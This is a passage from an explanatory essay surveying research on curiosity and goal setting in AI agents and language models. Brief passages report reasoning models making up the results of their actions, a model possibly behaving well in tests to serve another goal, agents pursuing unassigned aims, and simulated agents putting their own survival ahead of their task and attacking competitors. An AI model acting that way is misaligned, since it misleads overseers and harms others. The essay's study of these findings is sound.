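Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan later developed this idea for robots. A practical version rewards progress, measured by how far recent errors have fallen below earlier ones. A piano student who made ten mistakes last week and six this week would get a reward of four. A student who makes ten mistakes every week would get no reward, which would favour moving to a different piece.

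Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how its environment works. If the agent is considering several hypotheses, each called h, the gain is the sum over all of them of:

P(h, after) × log₂ [P(h, after) ÷ P(h, before)]

The agent has to act before it knows what it will observe, so it chooses the action with the highest expected gain, averaged over the outcomes it considers possible. Elmoznino and colleagues treat expected gain as the ideal curiosity reward. This reward is rarely practical, because the agent would need a probability for every way its environment might work.

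Expected information gain also has a place in active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, in which brains act to minimize surprise. Taken literally, the theory seems to recommend sitting in a dark room where nothing happens. In its usual formulation, however, the agent scores each plan by:

expected information gain + expected match with preferred outcomes

Under Friston's theory, a hungry agent in a dark room would turn on the light to find out where the food is. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik agrees that learners look for violations of their predictions, but she considers the theory "very underspecified" and hard to connect to experiments.

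### The noisy television

A reward for prediction error has a well-known flaw. Suppose that on each turn an agent can either press the button on a music box, which always plays the same one of eight notes, or look at a television that shows one of eight pictures at random. At first the agent gives every note and every picture a probability of 1/8. Each press doubles the probability the agent gives to the right note, but nothing can improve its predictions about the television. The table shows the rewards in bits.

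| Attempt | Prediction error: box | Prediction error: television | Learning progress: box | Learning progress: television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2nd | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3rd | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4th | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that seeks prediction error might start with the box, but after one press the box offers only 2 bits, while the television still offers 3. The agent moves to the television and stays there, never becoming sure which note the box plays. An agent that seeks learning progress presses the button until it knows the note, learns nothing from the television, and looks for something else.

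Elmoznino and colleagues proved that, for an ideal learner:

expected prediction error = expected information gain + noise

An ideal learner that knew the box always plays the same note would expect 3 bits of information and no noise from the first press, but no information and 3 bits of noise from the television. A reward for prediction error is the same in both cases.

The example assumes the agent already knows the pictures are random. Otherwise it would first make some progress by learning how often each picture appears, and would leave the television a little later.

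### Agents with a built-in curiosity reward

In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues built a curiosity module that rewarded an agent for errors in predicting the next screen of a video game. The module predicted features of the screen instead of its pixels:

reward = ‖actual features − predicted features‖²

It learned these features by working out which action the agent had taken between one screen and the next, so they tended to leave out things the agent could not affect, such as the moving leaves in LeCun's example. But if the agent holds the television's remote control, its own actions change the picture, and the noise can attract the agent again.

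Random network distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, rewards novelty. One network has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce the list. It does badly on unfamiliar screens, so its error indicates how new a screen is:

reward = ‖random network's output − second network's output‖²

The method became famous for its results on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which players score no points until they have climbed ladders, avoided a skull and reached a key. An agent that tries random moves almost never gets that far. With the novelty reward, an agent beat the average human score without having seen a person play.

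Later researchers have mostly tried to make such rewards robust to noise. Hou and colleagues use one network to predict what will happen and another to estimate the first network's error before its latest update. The reward is the estimated earlier error minus the current error, a form of learning progress. Their agents explored more of a three-dimensional maze than agents with other rewards, and scored higher in Atari games.

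Curiosity rewards have not yet produced agents that explore as well as people. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) let adults and children play the Minecraft-like game Crafter for up to 20 minutes, without explaining its aims or showing a score. Some players asked themselves questions aloud, such as "What does sleep mean?" and "Can I go in water?" The adults explored better on every measure than agents trained for a million steps with intrinsic rewards. However, adults already know that trees provide wood, so curiosity alone does not explain the gap.

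Lidayan and colleagues also tested whether better explorers visited more varied situations, gained more information or had more empowerment. Empowerment is the amount of information, in bits, that an agent's choice of action can give about what happens next. A dimmer with eight brightness levels gives its user 3 bits of empowerment, an ordinary light switch gives 1, and a dial that sets a random brightness gives none. In the 2025 version of the study, only variety and empowerment were consistently related to people's progress. In the published version, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) found that all three were, though the link with information gain was weaker in children.

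Children don't always avoid noise either. Yiu and colleagues showed 80 children and 120 adults three machines that made stars. One always made stars of the same size, one let the user control the size, and one made random sizes. When choosing a machine to make new things with, 75% of adults and 49% of children took the controllable one. When choosing one to play with, 59% of adults still took it, but the children's choices were spread about evenly over all three.

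### How language models explore when asked

Many early tests of exploration in language models used multi-armed bandits, which are like rows of slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Suppose one machine pays out 60% of the time and another 40%. A player who tries each once has a 16% chance of losing on the better machine and winning on the worse one. If the player then sticks with the machine that paid out, they will keep playing the worse one.

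In *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave language models bandit problems, putting the rules and the results so far in the prompt. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) reports that models of that generation largely failed unless the prompt also summarized the results. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 still struggled when two machines' payout rates differed by only 0.2. But even a perfect result would not show curiosity, because a bandit player explores to win more money.

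In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) used a more open-ended game, Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine them in pairs to discover new elements, such as steam from water and fire. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. Pan and colleagues compared four models with data from 29,493 people.

| Player | Average number of elements discovered in 500 attempts |
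|---|---|
| o1 | 177 |
| People | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |

Part of the difference came from which elements the players chose. "Human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one, so a good player will try "human" more often. People considered both how useful an element was likely to be and how rarely they had tried it. Likely usefulness had almost no effect on the three weaker models' choices, but it affected o1's choices even more than people's.

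Pan and colleagues suggest that the weaker models decided too early. In Llama 3.1 70B, activity related to how rarely an element had been tried peaked in layer 2, while activity related to usefulness peaked in layer 72, so the model may have chosen before it had fully processed usefulness. This fits the success of o1, which reasons before it answers. But o1 may also have remembered some of the game's recipes, which players have posted online. Because the instructions told every model to discover new elements, the study measured how well they explore, not whether they would do so unasked.

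### What language models do unasked

Observing whether a language model asks questions of its own is a more informative test of curiosity than a questionnaire. A questionnaire would be easiest, but the model can answer it by repeating what people have written about themselves, as it can with questions about self-awareness.

In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025), annotators checked whether models responded to a statement by seeking information. Given a statement about social rituals at football matches in Brazil, a model would count as curious if it asked about popular traditions there, but not if it said it was "intrigued" and then described the chanting and dancing without asking anything.

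In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues examined questions in four collections of chatbot conversations, one of which had human-written replies. Only 17–28% of the questions were curiosity-oriented, such as "Why did this happen?" Most of the others helped with the task or kept the conversation going, such as "What format should I use?" or "Would you like me to continue?"

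Borah and colleagues do not claim that the models had any inner curiosity, and their categories wouldn't establish it. "What assumptions are you making?" counts as a curious question, but a teacher who already knows the answer might ask it to make a pupil think. To show that a question sought information, a tester would also have to check whether the model used the reply.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents investigate useful things they come across by chance. They placed complete solutions in the agents' environments, for example in a file called "solution.sh", and recorded how often the agents saw the solution and how often they opened or used it.

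In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of attempts but opened or used it in only 37–50%. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday jobs such as managing email, one model saw, in 97.5% of attempts, a note about a command that would reveal the solution, but it ran the command in only 0.5%.

The models were less likely to use a solution they had found when they had an extra tool for editing files. Reluctance to cheat might explain why an agent left the solution alone, but it doesn't explain this difference. Engländer and colleagues suspect that the agents fell back on familiar ways of using the tool instead of examining their surroundings. On Terminal-Bench, one model's rate of using the solution rose from 11% at low reasoning effort to 37% at high effort.

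The solution would have helped with the task, so even an agent with no curiosity had a reason to open it. Opening it would therefore have been weak evidence of curiosity. The fact that these agents ignored it anyway is strong evidence that they rarely investigate the unexpected.

### Curiosity bonuses for reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check. A model trained this way may find one approach that works and keep repeating it, so several teams have added a bonus for variety.

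*CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration, 2025) rewards a model for producing answers to which it assigns a low probability. It adds a second bonus when several estimates of the model's expected performance disagree. *Count Counts* (2025) estimates how often the model has reasoned in a similar way before and gives a larger bonus for rarer reasoning. Both methods improved results on difficult reasoning problems.

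*CDE* also describes a "calibration collapse", in which a model's confidence stops matching its accuracy during training. It suggests that rewarding only the final answer causes this, and that a bonus for unlikely answers could help. If so, the bonus would improve a kind of self-knowledge as well as the variety of the model's answers.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) argues that bonuses for novelty in a model's output are useful but don't amount to curiosity, because they don't measure what the model learns about its environment. Similarly, a cook doesn't learn how a dish tastes by writing its recipe in ten different ways.

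Amayuelas and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, set four conditions for a curious agent and suggest a test for each:

- **Prediction:** The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions. The tester compares its predictions with what happens.
- **Learning:** The agent's predictions improve because of what it observes. They should improve more than those of a copy that did not see the same things.
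- **Choice:** The agent chooses actions partly for what it expects to learn. Given two actions of similar value to the task, it should prefer the more informative one, and the preference should disappear if the tester removes its intrinsic reward.
- **Memory:** The agent keeps what it has learned after its context window has been cleared, for example in notes.

A fifth condition, which applies only to open-ended curiosity, is that the agent must also decide what to investigate. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs, doesn't meet it because people supply the problem and the scoring rule. AutoDiscovery comes closer because it chooses its own questions, but only about datasets that people provide. It measures how much an experiment changes a language model's belief in a hypothesis and uses that change to guide its search.

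Defenders of ordinary language models can reply that a model's predictions improve as its context fills with observations. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this could satisfy the first two conditions, but object that the model doesn't choose its actions to improve its predictions and that it loses the improvement when the context is gone. The objection about choice is stronger. Lasting memory seems too strict a requirement, as it was for flexibility, because someone with severe amnesia can still be curious about what is behind a door.

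### Real curiosity or an imitation

Having to reward a system for exploring doesn't tell us whether its curiosity is genuine. Evolution presumably gave people their curiosity by favouring ancestors who explored, and we don't call human curiosity an imitation.

A more useful test is whether an agent still seeks information after training ends and the bonus stops. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025), which rewards a chatbot for learning about its user, cites a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng and colleagues about bonuses that depend only on changes in a score attached to each state. Suppose the score is 0 in a hall and 5 in a cellar. Ignoring any discount for delay, an agent gains 5 points by going down to the cellar and loses them when it comes back. Such a bonus can speed up learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best. An agent that learned the best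 policy would therefore end up no more curious than one that learned it without the bonus.

Most rewards for surprise or novelty don't have this form, so they can have lasting effects. They may still produce only a fixed habit, such as pressing every new button once. To check for this, a tester could give the system two new buttons, one with a learnable effect and one with random effects. A system with a fixed habit would treat the buttons alike, while a curious system would tend to return to the learnable button until it could predict the result, then move on.

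A language model might also have picked up curious behaviour from human writing. If it only says it is intrigued, as in the Brazilian football example, it is fair to call this imitation. But if it investigates, uses what it finds and gives up some reward to do so, it has the tendency the criterion requires. Whether it feels curious is a separate question, as with self-awareness.

### Gopnik's comparison with children

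Gopnik argues that today's AI lacks the curiosity that makes children such good learners. As an example, she describes her two-year-old son trying to eat an avocado with a spoon. He bangs the spoon on it, turns it over and gets very little into his mouth. She sees this as a series of experiments, like those a scientist tries before writing a grant proposal.

She considers generative AI a "cultural technology", like print or a library, that gives people access to what others have worked out. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), from her research group, similarly contrasts passing on knowledge with seeking the truth. On this view, a language model can explain what people know about avocados but won't investigate one by banging it with a spoon. She was still contrasting children with AI in July 2026, in The Humanist Review's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*.

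In their October 2025 conversation, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that reasoning models could already prove theorems and solve economics problems that nobody had seen before. Gopnik replied that the models were reproducing patterns of reasoning from their training text. She said she would be impressed if they designed experiments that revealed something new about the world, and Cowen answered that they already did so in biology.

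AI systems have produced new proofs that no library contained, which is hard to reconcile with comparing AI to a library. But people usually choose the problems, so these proofs don't show that AI looks for new questions, and Gopnik's point about curiosity largely holds.

Her argument is weaker as a claim about what machines could ever do. Agents with intrinsic rewards, including those she and her colleagues tested in Crafter, do experiment, although less well than adults. Language models can also take part in experiments when a larger system such as AutoDiscovery provides the incentive.

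### What would count as a pass

To pass, a system should prefer the more informative of two equally rewarding actions without being told to explore. It should do this in several unfamiliar settings and move on when there is nothing left to learn. It shouldn't have to avoid randomness completely, because many of the children in the star-machine study would fail that test. It also shouldn't have to invent research questions, which most people rarely do.

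A tester could give a coding agent plenty of time to do a simple task in a folder that also contains an unexplained program. In half the trials, the agent would already know what the program does. A curious agent should run the program more often when it doesn't know. An agent that runs it equally often in both cases may just be thorough.

Developers have good reasons to discourage agents from seeking information unasked, since a customer who asks for a bug fix may not want an agent looking through unrelated files. An agent's failure to explore could therefore result from training to stay on task.

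The shop-bought chess computer fails this criterion because it never looks for information beyond what it needs to choose a move. The agents built by Hou and colleagues have a good claim to pass within their mazes and games. So does WorldLLM, a system that Amayuelas and colleagues say meets their first four conditions. It keeps written hypotheses about a simulated world and chooses actions to test them, without any reward from a task. But the version that worked best seeks prediction error, so a noisy television might still distract it.

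The language models that Engländer and colleagues tested showed little sign of curiosity, since they often ignored information that would have solved their task. Those models date from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are much better at exploring unfamiliar games such as those in ARC-AGI-3. But winning those games requires exploration, so good scores don't show whether the models would explore unasked.

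## Goal setting: from subgoals to chosen ends

A woman asks her gardener to cut the hedge, and he starts cutting. He is pursuing a goal she gave him. When he stops to sharpen his blunt shears, he sets himself a subgoal. Later he sees a trellis against a bare wall, next to a packet of sweet pea seeds, and works out that she wants the peas planted there, although she hasn't said so. In the evenings he tries to breed a blue rose, which nobody asked him to do.

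The gardener has moved through four levels of goal setting: pursuing a given goal, breaking it into subgoals, inferring an unstated goal, and choosing an end that nobody assigned. At each level, the system determines more of the goal itself. A higher level isn't always harder, since a child who decides to dig a tunnel to Australia has chosen an end but can't achieve it.

People who disagree about whether machines set goals often have different rungs in mind. Someone who has watched a coding agent write itself a to-do list may say that machines obviously set goals, while someone thinking of the blue rose may say that they never do. Most software for LLM agents isn't designed for the top rung. *Autonomous Question Formation for Large Language Model-Driven AI Systems* (2026) points out that its design assumes the task comes from outside.

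### What it takes to have a goal

Richard Sutton thinks that having a goal is the essence of intelligence. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he endorsed a definition by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". In reinforcement learning, the goal is to get reward. Sutton argued that a system without a goal can't tell good actions from bad ones, so it can't learn which actions to take.

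Sutton denied that LLMs have a goal in this sense. Patel suggested that their goal was to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Sutton replied that this was not a "substantive goal", because predicting a token doesn't change the world. Patel then brought up the models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton granted that such a system could have the goal of finding a proof, which people had in some way given it.

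This concession covers a lot of current AI. Sutton's argument fits a network that is still learning to predict text. But developers then reward models for correct answers, and a coding agent changes files and sees whether the program runs. Sutton could reply that the reward stops when training ends, but the agent can still tell from an error message that its repair has failed, and try another.

Sutton's requirement is at the lowest level. He told Patel that the reward is "arbitrary" and might be winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts. He also explained how a system can learn to value intermediate steps. A chess program learns to estimate its chance of winning from each position. Capturing a piece usually raises the estimate, and the increase rewards the capture long before the game ends. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he still called having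 a goal "a central part of the mind", without requiring the mind to choose it.

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that a general intelligence must be able to choose its own ends, including which problems to work on. He thinks that people make progress by noticing problems, such as a conflict between two of their ideas, and guessing at explanations that would solve them. In his essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that a general intelligence could play chess for its own reasons or refuse to play at all. The shop-bought chess computer has a goal in Sutton's sense but not in Deutsch's. The two men differ over what counts as a goal, and could still agree on every fact about how the computer works.

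A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* objects that an intelligent system's goals don't have to be its own, since we can easily imagine an intelligent servant. A wartime codebreaker who works only on the messages she is given is intelligent. Deutsch could answer that she still decides which pattern in a message to pursue, and that she could have chosen another job.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett treated goals as part of how an observer explains a system, which avoids the question of whether the system "really" has them. Sutton (2020), in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, applied this idea to a thermostat. The people who live in a house can best understand the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms warm, but a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts. *Rich Sutton*, a page of notes on an essay he wrote in 2016, gives his general rule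 that a system seeks a goal if we understand it better through its outcomes than through its mechanisms.

By this rule, Sutton's verdict on LLMs is too harsh when applied to LLM agents. If someone tells a good coding agent to fix a bug, the most useful prediction is that the bug will soon be gone, and nobody could work that out by reading the model's billions of weights.

Dennett's approach has also led to a way of measuring goals. MacDermott and colleagues (2024) judge how goal-directed a system is by how well a supposed goal predicts its behaviour. But several goals can predict the same behaviour. A gardener who cuts the hedge every Friday might care about the hedge, the wages or the conversation. His employer could test this by changing the circumstances, for example by offering to pay him to stay at home. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language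 Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss MacDermott's work and point to a more worrying version of this problem, in which an AI system behaves well in a test because doing so serves some other goal.

### Pursuing a given goal

A system can fail at a goal because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. To separate the two, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, defined goal-directedness as:

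(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that the system did as well as its abilities allowed, so a system with poor abilities can still score 1. A score of 0 means that the system did no better than chance.

In one test, models got three to five simulated blocks and had to build the tallest tower they could from two of them. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement was slightly wrong, so they needed several to get a good estimate. Everitt and colleagues first had each model estimate the height of a single block in a separate task. From its errors, they calculated how tall its towers would be if it measured as carefully in the main test.

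Suppose two random blocks make a 15 cm tower on average, and a model's measuring skill should allow it to reach 17 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.75.

Most of the models scored below 1, and all of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but its towers were still shorter than they could have been.

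A model with a low score may still have goals. Developers also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. Everitt and colleagues compare this to people and animals, who weigh any explicit goal against background goals such as saving energy. Their test covers only the goal in the prompt and only models from early 2025 or earlier. It leaves out reasoning models, which often made up the results of their actions.

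### Subgoals and hints

Arghal and colleagues tested subgoals by asking GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, to navigate mazes drawn in text. In one maze, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the model first had to fetch a key. The prompt explained what keys and doors do. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 attempts.

The team then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When a maze had two equally short routes, the model tended to take the one with a key on it. Keys matter in most of the games people write about, so the model may have learned to fetch them even when it doesn't need them. Real subgoal setting requires a system to recognise why a step is useful and to skip it when it isn't.

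The model's internal activity provides better evidence that it was planning. Arghal and colleagues trained probes, like those in the Othello research, to read the model's approximate position, the goal's location and the next several moves from this activity. The model's choices were broadly consistent with this internal map. Its activity contained more of the long-range plan before it reasoned in text, and mostly concerned the next move afterwards.

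Goal inference means working out what someone else wants from hints such as a key beside a door or a packet of seeds beside a trellis. One version is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's actions and looks for a reward that would explain them. The original methods assume that the person acts perfectly, so if someone killed her roses by mistake, a program using these methods would infer that she wanted them dead. Later methods allow for mistakes, but they still depend on a good account of how people make them.

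The interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 test goal inference by leaving players to discover what counts as winning.

### Machines that propose their own tasks

Researchers call an agent autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end", if it sets its own goals and finds it rewarding to reach them. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) describes how such agents developed from work on curiosity. Besides seeking information, an autotelic agent picks a goal, such as building a tower of three blocks, and practises until it can achieve it.

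Many of these agents choose goals by their expected learning progress. Suppose a robot keeps a record of how often it reaches each goal:

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Progress | Chance of being chosen next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0% |
| Stack three blocks | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 80% |
| Stack four blocks | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 20% |
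| Balance a block on its corner | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The robot uses recent progress to predict future progress, so it mostly practises stacking three blocks. Once it can do that reliably, progress on that goal stops and it spends more time on four. Designers usually add some random choices, because otherwise the robot would never detect that a goal it had stopped practising had become possible. People may choose goals in a similar way. An earlier study by Molinaro and others concluded that learning progress drives the goals people choose for themselves.

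In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied a related idea to language models. One model both proposes programming puzzles and solves them. To propose a puzzle, it usually writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model is then given part of this information and has to work out the rest, either by predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, or writing a program that fits several examples. Because the model writes the puzzles and the computer can check every answer, people don't have to write or mark them.

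The model earns a reward of 1 for solving a puzzle. For proposing one, it earns:

- 0, if its success rate on the puzzle is 0% or 100%
- 1 − success rate, in all other cases

Suppose the model tries each puzzle eight times. The proposal earns nothing if the model succeeds every time, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if it succeeds four times, and 1 − 0.125 = 0.875 if it succeeds only once. The rule therefore gives the highest reward for puzzles that the model can barely solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. To favour moderate difficulty, they could have multiplied the success rate by the failure rate, which gives the highest reward at a 50% success rate.

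The reward under this rule also doesn't depend on whether the model is learning. A puzzle that the model solves by a lucky guess one time in eight will earn 0.875 however often it comes up, while an agent that sought learning progress would lose interest. Zhao and colleagues avoid the worst cases, the programming equivalent of the noisy television, by rejecting programs whose output changes from one run to the next.

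With this method, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model with seven billion weights, improved its average score from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests and from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests. It didn't practise on any puzzles written by people, although it had already learned from a large amount of human text and code.

This is an impressive way to learn, but it doesn't reach the top rung. The model was like a student who writes her own practice questions for an exam that someone else has set. Zhao and colleagues chose the subject (programming), the three kinds of puzzle and the reward. The block-stacking robot has the same limitation if its designers wrote its list of goals.

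### Agents without a task

A more direct way to look for chosen ends is to give an agent no task and see what it does. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), Szeider ran six models three times each. Every agent had a memory and could send messages to a human operator. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's last response in one cycle was passed to the next as a note to itself. Szeider sorted the 18 runs by what the agents mainly did.

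| Model | Carried out a project | Experimented on itself | Philosophized about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent wrote an analysis of how ants find food by following scent trails. It designed a search algorithm with an extra scent that warns ants away, wrote a program to test the algorithm, and looked for bugs by reasoning through the code because it couldn't run it. A Gemini agent predicted its first action in the next cycle, got it wrong, and planned to make an easier prediction.

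The prompt told these agents that they could do what they wanted, but also that they must "proactively choose what to explore", which rules out doing nothing. Szeider also used settings that allowed most of the models little randomness, so it is less surprising that some of them did the same kind of thing three times. Szeider thinks the patterns probably come from the models' training.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 each on its own copy of a simulated island for 30 hours. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, but the agents had no score or task. The island returned to its original state every hour, while the agents kept their notes.

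The agents built towers, played a kind of basketball and tested how far they could throw things. One drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. Another celebrated a record of 50 throws and catches of a cube, then checked its data and found that the cube had never left its hands. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

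What the agents learned was useful later. Cloos and colleagues gave them an hour to build as many five-block towers as possible, and did the same with 13 new agents. Twelve cubes are enough for only two towers, but throwing the rock hard enough produces more cubes. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the new ones. When the researchers deleted every mention of the rock trick from one agent's notes, it built two towers instead of six.

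The agents' starting files described them as curious and easily bored, and the harness prompted them to continue whenever they stopped, so these runs don't show what they would have done without encouragement. But the files didn't mention sailboats or juggling records. The agents chose those subjects themselves.

Molinaro and colleagues compared models' choices with people's in a simpler setting. On each of 144 turns, players chose one of six potions and tried to make it by guessing which ingredients to add and in what order. Some potions needed two ingredients and others needed four. After the game, players took a surprise test on all the recipes. The 175 people tended to work through the potions and then practise them in rotation. They succeeded on 40% of turns and got 64% of the test right. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse on the test,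 because they kept making potions they had already worked out. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, with a nearly perfect test score.

Molinaro and colleagues see the repetition as a way of collecting easy successes. But the game showed players after every turn whether they had succeeded, so the models might reasonably have inferred that the experimenters wanted as many successes as possible. In that case, the experiment shows which goal the models inferred from the game rather than which goal they would choose for themselves.

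Agents with an assigned task can also adopt aims of their own. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that agents in an evaluation had pursued an aim nobody had given them. *OpenLife* (2026) describes a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami in which LLM agents that were short of resources sometimes put their own survival ahead of their task and attacked competitors.

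Such behaviour may be less independent than it looks. An agent has to survive to finish almost any task, so survival is a natural subgoal. It becomes an end in its own right only if the agent keeps pursuing it when it no longer helps with the task.

### Whose end is it?

A sceptic can trace all these choices back to training. The island agents drew hearts and played basketball because people do, and the models learned from text that people wrote. Even agents with their own rewards get them from somewhere. Cloos and colleagues note that in earlier autotelic systems, an engineered signal still determines what counts as progress.

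As with curiosity, this argument would count against people. A violinist may love music because her parents played it every evening, but we wouldn't conclude that her ambition is theirs.

A better test of whether someone has chosen an end is what they do about it afterwards. The violinist practises when nobody is listening, gives up other pleasures to do it, and could decide at thirty that she would rather teach. By contrast, a man who opens a window because a hypnotist told him to, and then makes up a reason, will probably never think about the window again.

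The island agents did fairly well by this standard. The one that cancelled its juggling record was holding itself to a standard nobody else had set. The agents started out identical but developed different interests, partly because of what happened to them. The agent that drew the sailboat was the only one that never recorded how to jump onto the hills, and it spent most of its time drawing on the ground. Chance could explain some of these differences, but each agent also kept notes on its discoveries and mistakes, and these influenced its later choices.

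A goal can be an agent's own even if the agent would drop it when someone else needs something. These agents would probably abandon their drawings as soon as someone gave them a job, just as a novelist stops working on her own novel when her baby cries.

Developers have much more control over models than parents have over children, and this difference is harder to dismiss. A developer who dislikes what a model chooses can retrain it until it chooses something else. Some people will think that an end belongs to the developer if the developer picked it in advance and trained the model until it adopted it. This objection is strongest for ends that developers deliberately instil, and weaker for the sailboat, which presumably nobody at Anthropic had planned.

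### A pass on each rung

Since a system can be on one rung without reaching the next, a tester should report each separately.

| Rung | To pass, a system should |
|---|---|
| Pursuing a given goal | Do clearly better than chance, and try again after a setback |
| Setting subgoals | Take a step that pays off only later, and skip it when it isn't needed |
| Inferring an unstated goal | Act on the right goal in a situation where a plausible wrong guess would lead to a different action |
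| Choosing an end | Pick something that nobody suggested, keep at it when it has a cost, and be able to revise it for a reason |

The chess computer meets the lowest level, and arguably the next, because it can sacrifice a piece to win later. GPT-OSS-20B could set a subgoal but didn't reliably skip the useless key. The island agents did better when they had towers to build, since those that threw the rock did so because they needed more blocks. There is also a good case that the best agents of late 2026 can infer goals, at least in games.

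The island agents come closest to passing at the highest level. They picked their own activities, returned to them and sometimes revised them. But they had nothing else to do, so they did not have to give anything up to pursue them. A tester could give an agent a series of small paid jobs, with free time in between and no prompts to continue. The agent would pass if it went back to its own project each time and occasionally turned down a job to finish it.

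## ARC-AGI-3: exploration, modelling and goal inference in one test

Most of the experiments described so far test one capacity at a time. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests several together. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists four abilities that the games measure: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. ARC-AGI-3 is probably the closest existing test to the five criteria, although the list does not include self-awareness and its "goal-setting" is narrower than the name suggests.

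### What a player sees and does

A game starts with a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A person sees a picture, while a language model usually receives the 4,096 cells as text. The player can press five keys, undo an action and click on any cell, though many games use only some of these controls. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player sees the new grid after each action, and nothing moves between actions.

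*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a game called ls20 from a preview version of the test. A player who presses a few keyboard keys and sees a small shape move each time can guess that the keys steer it. To finish level 1, the player has to find an object that changes the form of a door key, and use it until the key fits the exit door. Level 2 adds items that refill the player's limited supply of moves. In level 3 the door key must also be the right colour, and by level 8 the player can see only part of the map. The game doesn't announce these changes, so the player has to work out what is new and which earlier rules still apply.

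The designers tried to exclude anything a player could know from elsewhere. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognizable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". Each game has a four-character code instead of a title, because a title might give away the goal. To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for one program that could solve both. If that program was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

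ARC-AGI-3 is also designed to rule out luck, so a random player should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The limit is looser for the first level of each game, which serves as a tutorial. In the game ls20, random play solves the first level about once in 355 attempts.

Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. These hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practising on the public games should help less than practice did with the ARC puzzles.

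### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions an agent takes compared with people. Thinking is free, since only actions that reach the game count.

To set the human baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game without instructions. For each level, it ranked the people who finished by their number of actions and took the one in the middle, or the slower of the middle two. An agent's score for a level is:

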